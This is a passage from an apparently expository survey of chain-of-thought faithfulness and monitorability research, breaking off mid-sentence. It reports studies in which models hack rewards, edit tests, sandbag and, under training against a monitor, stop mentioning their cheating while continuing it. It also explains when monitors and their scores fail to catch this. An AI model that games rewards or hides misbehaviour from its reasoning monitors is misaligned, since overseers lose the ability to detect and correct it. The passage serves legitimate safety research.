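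Those rates come from two models from early 2025, and later models vary widely. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave the same six kinds of hint to 12 open models, using 498 questions. Among answers that a hint influenced, the share whose reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method and model family predicted this share better than model size did. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a user who sees only the answer would miss most of them.

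Measured faithfulness depends almost as much on the classifier as on the model. Young applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 influenced answers, and the overall faithfulness rates differed by up to 12.9 points. For hints that appealed to a user's opinion, two of the classifiers agreed barely more often than chance. A ten-point gap between two studies may therefore come entirely from how they classified the answers.

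Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the test confuses unfaithful with incomplete reasoning. A short text has to omit most of what happens inside a model. They first reproduced the usual result with three small models, where at least 80% of the responses that switched answers did not mention the hint. They then sampled many responses to each question and measured the chance that at least one of $k$ responses would mention it. For the professor hint, this chance reached nearly 90% for one model with 16 samples but stayed below 50% for the other two. Extra samples made little difference for hints hidden in metadata or in the layout of the examples.

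This shows that the model can mention the professor, but it is of limited use to a monitor, which normally reads one response. If each response had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 independent responses would mention it 89% of the time. The argument is a better objection to calling the rest of the text a fabrication. A hint can lead a model to reason towards B, and that reasoning can then produce the answer B. Zaman and Srivastava found evidence that part of a hint's effect passes through the chain of thought even when the text never mentions the hint.

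### Cutting or altering the reasoning

Another kind of test changes the chain of thought but not the question. Lanham and colleagues developed several versions in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). Researchers can stop the reasoning early, add a mistake to it, paraphrase it or replace it with dots, and then count how often the model's answer changes.

In solution A, for example, a researcher could change "4 groups of three" to "5 groups of three" and let the policy finish. If it answers £10, the answer depended on that line. If it still answers £8, it may not have used the line, or it may have corrected the error without comment, as models in *RFEval* sometimes did. The researcher can't tell which happened from the answer alone, and the two explanations have opposite implications for faithfulness.

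The test measures whether the answer depends on the text, not whether the text gives the real reasons. Zaman and Srivastava took chains of thought that had failed the hint test and replaced each with three dots. The answer changed more than 20% of the time in many settings, and 60% of the time in one, so the same chain of thought could fail one test of faithfulness and pass another.

Low dependence on written reasoning can also be a sign of ability. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* notes that, on Lanham and colleagues' measure, a 13-billion-parameter model appeared more faithful than both smaller and larger models in the same family. A larger model can answer more questions without written reasoning, so damaging that reasoning won't change its answers to them.

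In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b with three methods. At many points in each chain of thought, they made the model answer immediately, used a classifier to predict its final answer from its activations, and asked a second language model whether the text so far had indicated an answer. On MMLU questions, which mostly require recall, the first two methods often found the final answer near the beginning, long before the text indicated one. On GPQA questions, the accuracy of all three methods rose more gradually and at more similar rates, especially for DeepSeek-R1. Stopping once the classifier was confident reduced token use by up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA, with similar accuracy.

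The team calls the early-answer cases performative reasoning. The name goes a little beyond the evidence, because a person may also have a strong first guess and then check it honestly. Backtracking and sudden realisations occurred almost entirely in responses where the classifier's prediction also shifted a lot, which suggests these passages usually reflect real uncertainty.

Classifier results also need careful interpretation. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) ran a similar test on a distilled 7-billion-parameter model and could not reproduce the early readability, although the smaller model and different classifier may explain that. In a secondary analysis, just before the text first mentioned an option that the model would later reject, the classifier identified that option 79% of the time and the eventual answer only 30% of the time. The classifier may therefore have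 been detecting the next word rather than a decision.

### Predicting answers to changed questions

If a chain of thought describes the method a model used, it should help a reader predict what the model will do on a similar problem. Researchers test this by showing a reader the original question and the reasoning, then asking the reader to predict the model's answer to a changed version of the question. A second reader makes the same prediction without the reasoning, and the difference in accuracy measures how much the reasoning helped.

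A reader of solution A would predict that 30 pens cost £20, while a reader of solution C, which divides by three and adds 2, would predict £12. If the policy that wrote C answers £20, C did not describe a method that the policy applies consistently.

The comparison with the second reader is needed because anyone who can do the sum will predict £20 for a competent model, whatever its working contains. The model also writes new reasoning for the new question, so a wrong prediction may mean only that it chose another method. A correct prediction does not prove that the text is complete, because, as Zaman and Srivastava point out, reasoning can be detailed enough for an observer to reproduce the answer and still omit the hint that prompted it.

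### Asking a monitor

The most practical evaluation measures whether a monitor, usually a language model, can detect a behaviour from the chain of thought, not whether the chain of thought is faithful. Researchers choose a behaviour that they can label without reading the chain of thought, such as tampering with a test, and compare the monitor's predictions with the labels. The result applies only to that behaviour and that monitor.

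OpenAI scores monitors with g-mean², which *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) also uses. In its basic form, it is the product of two rates:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of bad cases that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of good cases that it does not flag. Suppose 20 of 100 programs cheat, and the monitor flags 16 of them and 8 of the 80 honest ones. The TPR is 0.8 and the TNR is 0.9, so the score, which is their product, is 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and one that flags at random with probability 0.5 scores about 0.25.

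The score does not depend on how common cheating is, so it can be used to compare models that cheat at different rates. For the same reason, it does not show how much work a monitor creates. If only 20 programs in 1,000 cheated, this monitor would still score 0.72, but it would flag 98 honest programs along with 16 dishonest ones.

Planted hints need an adjustment, because nobody can tell which individual answers the hint caused. Suppose a model chooses option B 10% of the time without a hint and 60% of the time with one. The hint must account for at least

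$$R = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1} = \frac{0.6 - 0.1}{0.6} \approx 0.83$$

of the hinted B answers, where $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the rates with and without the hint. If the monitor reports the hint's influence in half of those answers, its TPR counts as 0.5 ÷ 0.83 = 0.6. This is generous to the monitor. The true share could be as high as 100%, and the monitor gets full credit for flagging 83% of the answers even if some are the wrong ones.

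### OpenAI's evaluations

OpenAI released the broadest set of such tests in December 2025. *Monitoring Monitorability*, which later appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, describes them. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) summarises the design, which has 13 evaluations in 24 environments and three ways of establishing what the monitor should find.

- Intervention evaluations change something in the prompt or environment, as a hint does, and test whether the monitor can detect why the behaviour changed.
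- Process evaluations use problems with few possible solutions. Experts list the theorems that a correct solution could use, and the monitor has to find one of those routes in the reasoning.
- Outcome-property evaluations use behaviour that the researchers can verify from the output, such as cheating on a programming task.

In almost every setting, a monitor that read the chain of thought did much better than one that saw only actions and final outputs. Most of the models were fairly monitorable, but scores were very low on Scruples, which tests whether a model's reasoning shows that it is flattering the user.

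Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. To separate this from model size, OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute differed by up to a factor of 100, and compared them at equal ability. A smaller model that reasoned at length could often match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. However, it needed more computation to produce an answer and was sometimes slightly less capable, a trade-off that OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. The company trained each model only once, and one of them did not fit the trend. If the finding holds, length penalties that save tokens could also make models harder to monitor.

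Follow-up questions also improved detection, especially when the model's original reasoning was short. After a response, the researchers asked the model, for example, whether it had used the hint in a meaningful way, and gave the monitor its new reasoning. The new chain of thought helped the monitor more than the model's replies to the questions did.

OpenAI applied the evaluations at successive points in two of its large reinforcement learning runs. Monitorability rose in the early steps and then changed little overall. Part of the early rise may be due to longer reasoning, which reinforcement learning often produces. Two runs at one company can't rule out a decline in larger runs or under other rewards. *RFEval* reports that reinforcement learning can reduce faithfulness, based on comparisons within two families of 7-billion-parameter models. Both findings could be true, because a chain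 of thought can become a poorer account of the whole computation and still mention the behaviour a monitor is looking for.

### Why the scores remain inconclusive

In one of OpenAI's large training runs, the monitor's score for detecting sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test) appeared to fall. Guan and colleagues later found that this was an artefact, because the model had mostly stopped sandbagging. For each problem, the evaluation compared 30 responses with the intervention to 30 without it, and it kept every problem where sandbagging was more common with the intervention. When an intervention has no effect, about half of such comparisons will still, by chance, show more sandbagging with it. The evaluation was therefore penalising the monitor for failing to detect an influence that did not exist.

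The corrected method uses 60% of the responses to decide whether an intervention had a real effect, and the rest to calculate the score. This removes the false decline, but after about step 600 too few sandbagging problems passed for the result to be worth reporting. A comparison between two models may also rest on different problems, because a hint may affect only one of them.

A low g-mean² score can have several causes. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes reasoning that omits the information, reasoning that contains it in a form others cannot easily understand, and a monitor that makes the wrong prediction from clear text. These causes need different remedies, and a developer cannot tell from the score alone which one applies.

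*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) acknowledged a deeper problem with tests of faithfulness. Researchers cannot observe a model's real reasoning separately and compare the text with it. They have since built tasks in which the output shows which intermediate calculations the model must have made. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) considers these useful, but notes that their ground truth is tied to particular tasks and may not carry over to others. OpenAI acknowledges similar limits in its monitorability tests. The environments may be unrealistic, models may recognise them as tests, and better-behaved models supply fewer examples of misbehaviour to detect. Harmless tests, such as identifying a theorem, still work with better-behaved models, but how well they predict the detection of real misconduct is an open question.

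### Reasoning that the model needs

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from many AI companies and institutes, gives a structural reason to expect some reasoning to be harder to fake. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, each token passes through a fixed number of layers, and information flows only from earlier layers to later ones. A result from a late layer can return to an early layer only if the model writes it down as a token and reads it back. A long enough series of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the text. Models also learn from human writing, so by default they use words in roughly their ordinary senses.

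Korbak and colleagues distinguish between a model needing to think out loud and tending to do so. A model may write out its reasoning on an easy question, though training could remove that tendency, but it can't solve a hard question without writing out its reasoning. In 2025, Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that monitoring had failed in earlier work because the tasks were ones where the model did not need the chain of thought and could use it to justify an answer it already had. The Anthropic hint experiments fit this description, since following a hint takes no reasoning.

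The argument has a gap because a model may need written reasoning to reach the answer but not for the part the monitor is meant to check. In a medical diagnosis, for example, it might have to write out conversions of laboratory values but account for the patient's age in a single pass through its layers. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) tested this possibility directly.

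The team gave Qwen3-8B difficult classification problems and counted the reasoning as necessary only if the model had less than a 1% chance of answering correctly without it. They removed one fact at a time from the prompt and sampled at least 1,000 responses with and without it to calculate the fraction $R$ for each fact. In diagnosing thyroid disease, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct responses, and a note that doctors had queried the patient's thyroxine influenced at least 24%. The reasoning in the chains of thought almost never used either fact. This cannot be because the model was justifying an answer it already had, since it needed the reasoning to answer correctly.

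A further experiment tested whether these facts could have affected the answer directly at the end, rather than through the written reasoning. The team took reasoning written without the fact and, at the point where the model settled on an answer, added the fact to the prompt while leaving the reasoning unchanged. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine query. The facts therefore had most of their influence through the written reasoning, apparently by biasing it slightly at many points without ever being stated as reasons.

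These influences were harmless, slight biases rather than plans, and the models had at most 31 billion parameters. Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to work when the behaviour itself requires many consecutive steps of reasoning, as complicated sabotage might. That is still a hypothesis. It doesn't cover harmful acts that need little reasoning, and it assumes that the model cannot disguise the steps.

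Current evidence on whether models can disguise their reasoning is fairly reassuring. In OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, researchers told 13 models to follow rules in their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. The leading models complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Larger models had more control over their reasoning, while longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning reduced it. However, following such rules is only a proxy for hiding a plan. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) found that the relationship between control and monitorability across 12 models depended on the instruction and evaluation used.

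Korbak and colleagues warned that fewer tasks would require written reasoning as models became able to do more within their layers. By October 2026, *Monitorability Is Trainable* had reported that such progress in recent leading models was already casting doubt on the future of monitoring.

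## What training does to the honesty of written reasoning

Written reasoning can become less informative because a model no longer needs to write its reasoning down, but rewards can also make it less informative even when the model still writes at length. If the grader reads the chain of thought and penalises misbehaviour mentioned there, the policy may stop mentioning it while continuing to misbehave. If the grader reads only the output, training can still change the reasoning, because the same model writes both. If the grader rewards the wrong behaviour, the policy may learn that behaviour while its reasoning still describes the task in the prompt.

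### When the grader reads the reasoning

Developers might put a chain-of-thought monitor into the reward because such monitors are good at finding cheating. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4o to monitor a stronger reasoning model as it trained on programming tasks. The model discovered two tricks that worked in nearly every task: ending the run before all the tests had finished, and skipping tests. A monitor with access to the chain of thought, actions and outputs caught 95% of these cases, compared with 60% for one with access to only the actions and outputs.

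The team then made the monitor's verdict part of the reward. They trained a less advanced model on tasks where it could edit the tests, although the prompt prohibited this. A response counted as cheating if it passed all the tests after any edits but failed at least one of the original tests. This measure of cheating did not depend on the monitor.

One model earned its reward just for passing the tests. It cheated more as training went on, and wrote openly about it. By halfway through training, a monitor that read only the chain of thought caught almost all the cheating. Another model earned the reward only if it passed the tests and the monitor did not flag its reasoning. It wrote more genuine solutions and cheated less, but it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor caught almost none of it.

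The same reward can produce both results, as the pen-pricing program shows. That program can pass its tests by always returning 8. Suppose the policy writes the four responses below.

| Program | Chain of thought | Reward for passing | GRPO advantage | Reward for passing unflagged | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices any number | Describes the method | 1 | +0.58 | 1 | +1 |
| Always returns 8 | Mentions the shortcut | 1 | +0.58 | 0 | −1 |
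| Always returns 8 | Does not mention it | 1 | +0.58 | 1 | +1 |
| Fails the test | Describes the method | 0 | −1.73 | 0 | −1 |

Adding the monitor to the reward makes the policy less likely to take shortcuts that it describes openly in its reasoning. If most cheating early in training is of this kind, total cheating falls. But a shortcut that the reasoning doesn't mention earns as much reward as an honest program, and on a task the policy can't solve honestly, it may be the only response that earns any.

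Baker and colleagues also tried the monitor as a filter, letting each model try up to 32 times until the monitor accepted a solution. Midway through training, the model trained without the monitor often failed to produce an acceptable solution because its reasoning was so frank about cheating. The model trained against the monitor always produced one. For roughly the first quarter of training, it produced more genuine solutions than the other model without getting more cheating past the monitor. After that, its accepted solutions contained cheating more and more often, while the other model's rate stayed low.

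A developer could in principle stop before that point. The team could locate it in these experiments because they had built tasks in which a program could recognise the main form of cheating. Without such a measure, a developer who sees fewer flags can't tell whether the policy has stopped cheating or only stopped mentioning it. The team therefore recommended leaving the chain of thought out of the reward, even if performance is somewhat worse as a result. Their result covers simple cheating that needs little planning, and they expected that complex schemes would be harder for a model to carry out without reasoning about them in the text.

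The finding complicates the case for process reward models, which also score the reasoning. Researchers had generally considered process feedback safer than outcome feedback because it discourages reaching right answers by wrong methods. Baker and colleagues point out that penalising stated intentions is also process feedback, and here it made the reasoning less informative. When a grader penalises an error such as "12 ÷ 3 = 6", the policy can earn the reward honestly by correcting the arithmetic. The danger is greatest when the policy can satisfy the grader by leaving a sentence out.

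### Accidental grading at three companies

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all reported training in which graders could read the chain of thought. Google's measurement is the clearest. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), analyses a small run that was not part of any production model. During the run, features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, while words related to hacking became 61% less common. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

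If the solution features track the number of hacks, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2), while openly described ones fell by only about 10%. On that assumption, the policy hacked more overall and mentioned its hacks less often. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning from the grader, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. Showing the reasoning to the grader therefore probably caused the decline in mentions, although this compares only two runs.

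A technical error at Anthropic exposed the reasoning of three released models to the reward function during training, according to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a post by the AI safety research group Redwood Research. The error affected about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and it also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A separate, earlier error had exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples, mostly near the end of training. Claude Opus 4's training had also exposed its reasoning, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear whether it wanted to avoid this.

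The post has no before-and-after measurement like Google's, so the effect on these models is uncertain. Redwood Research argues that preventing the mistake would have taken little work. It estimates that a few hours of checking random samples would have revealed the 8% error, and that one person could have built a fairly reliable safeguard in a couple of weeks. One possible check is to alter only the reasoning in a sample of responses and see whether the reward changes. Redwood Research also notes that Anthropic's safety case for these models did not rely much on monitoring their reasoning.

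The same post praised OpenAI for apparently having avoided the problem, but in May 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had made the same mistake in training several released models. The company had built a system to detect when a grader could read the reasoning, and found the cases by running it on earlier training runs. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the responses.

OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes two main kinds of evidence for this. First, seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the grader's scores. Graders with and without access to it agreed about as often as two graders without access whose prompts differed slightly. Second, the models' scores on monitorability evaluations OpenAI had released the previous December stayed fairly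 constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found that the accidental grading had not changed its monitorability score, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

### What OpenAI's evidence could miss

OpenAI had shown Redwood Research a draft and added information in response to its criticisms. Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis, and wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the additional concern the accident would otherwise have raised about releasing the models. The remaining concern is about effects too weak or too specific for OpenAI's tests to detect.

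The comparison of graders could miss a weak effect. Two graders that cannot see the reasoning might disagree on 3% of responses just because their prompts differ, and a further 1% of disagreements caused by the reasoning would be hard to notice. If a grader that saw the reasoning changed its score because of it in 1% of the responses it handled, and it handled 1.5% of all responses, the accident would have affected 0.015% of the training. OpenAI treats the size of its runs as commercially sensitive, but Redwood Research supposes that the whole run might have involved ten trillion tokens, in which case 0.015% is 1.5 billion tokens. This could be more reinforcement learning than almost any published experiment on the subject has used.

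The calculation assumes that slightly influencing many responses has the same effect as strongly influencing proportionally fewer. The reviewer knew of no strong evidence against this, but developers of the largest models may know of some.

A monitorability score could miss a very specific effect. Suppose a model mentioned power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the affected responses, and the grader lowered the reward only for those. That would be 15 responses per million (the review gives 150 because of a multiplication error). The policy might learn to leave out these remarks and otherwise reason as before, so its score on general tests would not change. OpenAI's staff told the reviewer that they thought this scenario unlikely but could not share their reasons. The reviewer estimated about a 3% chance that the training had suppressed mentions of such goals or of other worrying things.

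Even in this scenario, a monitor would probably still catch the model if it tried to do something harmful, because its reasoning about the action itself would not have changed. But developers would lose early evidence that the model had bad goals. They could then release a subtly misaligned model, or train later models on its outputs.

OpenAI also ran experiments in which it deliberately rewarded certain properties of the reasoning, such as sounding more confident. Various amounts of training did not change these properties, and all but one of the experiments exposed more samples than the accident did in any released model. Redwood Research finds this convincing for the properties that OpenAI tested, but expects other properties to change at different speeds. Training may remove a rare remark more easily than it changes the tone of everything a policy writes.

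The case rests partly on trust in OpenAI. The reviewer found it reasonable, assuming the unpublished details support it, but thought it would not convince someone who suspects OpenAI of cherry-picking its evidence.

### How output rewards reach the reasoning

Hiding the chain of thought from every grader would not protect it completely. In the basic policy gradient, the advantage of a response multiplies the gradient for all its tokens, including the reasoning:

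$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\hat A\left(\sum_{t \in c}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t) + \sum_{t \in o}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\right)\right]$$

Here $c$ is the set of positions in the chain of thought and $o$ is the set of positions in the output. $\hat A$ scales the first sum even though the grader that determines it reads only the output.

Suppose the policy sends its pen program to the user with a short note, and a grader penalises notes that admit the program always returns 8. If the policy is more likely to admit this in the note after mentioning it in its reasoning, then reasoning that leaves it out earns more on average, and the first sum makes that reasoning more likely. Removing the first sum would not entirely solve the problem, because the second sum changes the same parameters $\theta$ that produce the reasoning. As the policy becomes less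 likely to admit the fault in the note, it may also become less likely to mention it in its reasoning.

*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) credits Drori and colleagues (2025) with showing that monitorability can decline simply because one model writes both the reasoning and the graded output. It also cites Hadida and colleagues (2026), who found, according to their paper's title, that obfuscation learned this way can generalise to unseen tasks. Baker and colleagues had earlier raised the possibility that training outputs to comply with usage policies could also affect the reasoning, since the same parameters produce both.

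This indirect effect may matter more than the accidents. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that Claude models write out significantly less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models do, and that Anthropic's training is largely responsible. He suspects the main cause is the weak distinction Claude models make between the space for thinking and the output, rather than the 8% error. They sometimes think in the output, where graders can legitimately read it.

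Other indirect pressures can also make written reasoning less informative. Developers fine-tune some models on text written by earlier ones, so a new model can inherit uninformative reasoning even if nobody grades the reasoning it writes. OpenAI used its monitor to find and repair faulty training tasks, which leaves in place any fault that the policy exploits without mentioning it in its reasoning. Baker and colleagues call this pressure very slight and had seen no sign of harm from it. A KL penalty on the reasoning could have a similar effect, by keeping the text close to what the reference model would write while the reward changes what the policy does.

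### When the reward is for the wrong thing

Yan and Hewitt, at Columbia University, tested whether a wrong reward is enough to make reasoning uninformative when no grader objects to anything in the reasoning or the output's wording. They trained pairs of models from the same starting point on the same prompts. The control model in each pair learned from a reward that matched the stated task. The other learned from a reward that contradicted it. There were three tasks:

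- **Length.** The prompt sets a word limit, and the wrong reward goes to responses that exceed it.
- **Judging.** The prompt asks for a fair comparison of two responses, one by a Gemini model and one by a Claude model, that people liked equally. The wrong reward is highest for a score of 0.9 to 0.1 in Gemini's favour.
- **Coding.** The prompt asks for a program that passes all ten tests. The wrong reward goes to programs that pass at least one test and fail at least one.

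The researchers used three open models, gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano, and repeated each run three times. A monitor, GPT-5.6 Luna, received the prompt, the intended task and the chain of thought, and judged whether the model was pursuing the intended task or something else.

By the end of training, the models with the wrong reward hacked in 87% of their responses on average, compared with 5% for the control models. The monitor flagged only 18% of the hacking responses. On the length task, some responses reached three times the limit even though their reasoning was mainly about staying within it. On the judging task, the reasoning rarely mentioned a preference for Gemini. Results on the coding task varied widely between runs. When the reasoning included a draft of the program, the monitor could often detect that the draft was wrong, but in some runs the reasoning shrank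 to phrases such as "Output code".

A stronger monitor helped only where the text contained evidence it could use. GPT-5.6 Luna did better than the weaker GPT-4.1 mini on length and coding, but hardly any better on judging. The problem also did not depend on an open contradiction between the prompt and the reward. When the researchers removed the word limit from the prompt, monitorability fell for two of the three models. It rose for gpt-oss-120b, which tended to list the many topics it would cover, and the monitor treated a long list as a sign of a long response.

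Another test shows that written reasoning can cause a behaviour without stating it. The researchers gave untrained models the reasoning written by the trained ones and let them finish the response. On the length task, the untrained models exceeded the limit 85–93% of the time, even though the monitor had not recognised the behaviour from that reasoning.

The experiments are an extreme case because the wrong rewards applied to every prompt and, on the length and coding tasks, gave nothing for doing what the prompt asked. Real training tasks more often reward the intended behaviour along with an occasional loophole. Training ran for at most 800 steps and updated only small adapters, which are a limited set of parameters added to the model. The title's claim that wrong rewards degrade monitorability needs some care, because the starting models hardly ever hacked, so there was no earlier stage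 at which a monitor had detected these hacks well. The experiments show that monitorability was poor once the hacking had appeared, not that it fell from a high level.

### Describing the reward in the prompt

The models mostly reasoned about what the prompt asked for, so Yan and Hewitt tried putting a description of the actual reward into the prompt. Their method, reward description training, does not require anyone to know in advance what is wrong with the reward.

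1. During an ordinary training run, the researchers save responses and rewards for 50 separate prompts every ten steps.
2. They pick the five prompts whose rewards varied most, and a language model proposes eight descriptions of what the reward favours.
3. They try each description in the prompts of the untrained model and keep the one that raises its reward most.
4. They start training again from the beginning, and add the description to the prompt for half the responses in each group.
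5. Each update trains the model as if the description had not been there, so that it learns to bring up the reward without a reminder.

Adding the description to only half the responses was necessary because nearly all the reasoning mentioned the reward when the description was present. Good and bad responses then mentioned the reward equally often, so the update did not favour mentioning it.

The descriptions were often accurate. One description for the judging task was that the reward favoured Gemini's response regardless of quality. The trained models then wrote things like "We need to produce buggy solution", and the share of hacking responses that the monitor flagged rose from 18% to 85%. The table gives averages over the three models for two forms of the g-mean² score. One measures how well the monitor identifies hacking responses, and the other measures how well it identifies which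 reward the model trained on.

| Task | Hack rate, before and after | Detecting hacks | Detecting the wrong reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 100% → 78% | 0.21 → 0.47 | 0.32 → 0.68 |
| Judging | 98% → 100% | 0.02 → 0.38 | 0.02 → 0.27 |
| Coding | 62% → 60% | 0.16 → 0.25 | 0.17 → 0.82 |

The gap between the two coding scores is partly due to the definition of a hack. A program that fails every test does not count as a hack, so the monitor loses points if it flags a model that deliberately wrote a faulty program but failed every test.

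Some of the false alarms, however, were indeed mistakes by the monitor. On the judging task, the control models' descriptions correctly stated that the reward favoured an even score regardless of quality. The models repeated this in their reasoning, and the monitor flagged them even though they were doing what their developers intended.

The method also leaves most of the hacking in place, and its purpose is to make the hacking visible. A developer with an accurate description of a faulty reward would do better to repair the reward than to train a model whose output describes the reward's faults. The method is more useful when the fault is hard to repair, though it requires a second training run. The description is also a hypothesis, and if it misses a fault, the training doesn't particularly encourage the new model to mention it.

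### Why the findings differ

The model that Baker and colleagues trained without the monitor also learned from a faulty reward, since editing the tests counted as success. Yet a monitor caught nearly all its cheating, while Yan and Hewitt's monitor caught 18%. The kind of behaviour probably explains much of the difference. To cheat by editing tests, a model has to find the right files and make changes that work, and writing out a plan helps. The reward then reinforces the plan along with the result. Writing too much or preferring Gemini needs no plan, so the policy can learn either as a habit. Coding is less clear, but these problems were short and self-contained, and a capable model can write a faulty program for many of them without much planning.

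The pen example shows that a wrong reward can leave a behaviour unmentioned, and that a reward that depends on the written reasoning can remove mentions that were already there. When the reward depended only on passing the tests, the shortcut had an advantage of +0.58 whether or not the reasoning mentioned it, so training neither discouraged nor encouraged disclosure. Adding the monitor to the reward created a difference of 2 in favour of not mentioning the shortcut.

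How much the second kind of reward removes depends on the size of this difference and on how often the reward is applied. Baker and colleagues applied it to every response, using a monitor designed to detect stated cheating. OpenAI's accidental grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's responses, and its scores seem to have depended little, if at all, on the reasoning. The absence of a clear loss in that case doesn't rule out a large loss under direct pressure.

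Google and OpenAI also used different measurements. Google counted hacks and checked how many appeared in the reasoning, which directly tests for the expected damage. OpenAI's monitorability score averages over many behaviours, most of which the accidental grader was unlikely to penalise. A count like Google's would be the better test after accidental grading, but it is possible only for behaviour that developers can recognise without reading the reasoning.

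Reinforcement learning may also affect honesty by giving models more control over what they write. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI reported that both reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase this control. In OpenAI's earlier tests, more reinforcement learning had gone with less control. Wang, Low and colleagues also found that better pretrained models and some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought. They call measures of control and of reasoning without a chain of thought imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more capable.

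The UK's AI Security Institute has seen signs of this in its tests of leading models before release. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many properties that make AI agents monitorable were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. Some of the damage may be reversible, since *Monitorability Is Trainable* reports that further training improved monitorability in three models after earlier training had made their reasoning less informative.

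## Rewards meant to make reasoning transparent

Some rewards might make written reasoning more informative, even if others make it less so. Researchers have tried rewarding text that a reader can follow, text that mentions what influenced the answer, and text that lets an observer predict the model's behaviour.

### Reasoning in the reader's language

The simplest of these rewards checks which language the model reasons in. DeepSeek rewarded R1 for the share of words in its reasoning that were in the intended language, because R1-Zero had mixed English and Chinese. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that with this reward, results in mathematics stayed about the same and results in programming got slightly worse. The team accepted this because people prefer reasoning they can read.

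Models can shift much more strongly towards a dominant language. In *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025), a model trained with ordinary GRPO on Korean mathematics problems came to write only 0.3% of its words in Korean. Language rewards raised the share to more than 80%. One version gave a fixed bonus of 0.5 to responses that were mostly in Korean and met a minimum length. Without the minimum, the policy could have obtained the bonus with a very short response. In *Think Natively* (2025), removing the language reward made a multilingual model more accurate, but it then answered every question in English.

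In *ReasonXL*, Gurgurov, Röhr and colleagues (2026) switched two models from reasoning in English to reasoning in other languages. They fine-tuned them on translated reasoning, then applied Dr. GRPO with a reward for accuracy, language and layout and a penalty for repetition. The table gives average accuracy on six benchmarks before training, after fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning.

| Language | 3-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
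|---|---|---|
| German | 63.5 → 55.8 → 63.7 | 59.9 → 42.6 → 60.7 |
| Italian | 64.9 → 64.6 → 70.2 | 63.3 → 44.2 → 64.7 |
| Spanish | 66.0 → 62.5 → 63.0 | 69.9 → 51.7 → 57.6 |
| French | 64.5 → 60.9 → 61.8 | 67.9 → 45.4 → 58.7 |

The finished models reasoned entirely in the target language, even on subjects their reinforcement learning had not covered. Gurgurov and colleagues write that reinforcement learning recovered most of the loss in Spanish and French, but by their own figures it did so only for French in the larger model.

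A model can easily earn a language reward without gaming it, so the reward does little to make reasoning transparent. All four solutions to the pen problem are in English, so C and D would score as well as A.

### Convincing a weaker checker

A more ambitious reward is based on whether a reader can check the solution. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) began by showing that rewarding only correctness can make solutions harder to check. They used PPO to train a model on GSM8K problems, rewarding only correct answers. The model started solving each problem in several ways, and later its solutions became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

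The team's remedy is a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier.

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, using labels based on the final answer.
2. The prover writes solutions to a separate set of problems. Its prompt tells it at random to be either helpful or sneaky.
3. PPO rewards a helpful prover for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and a sneaky prover for wrong solutions that convince it.
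4. The next round starts both models afresh, with the provers' solutions added to the verifier's training data.

Let $V'$ be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average for the batch. The version that worked best used the reward

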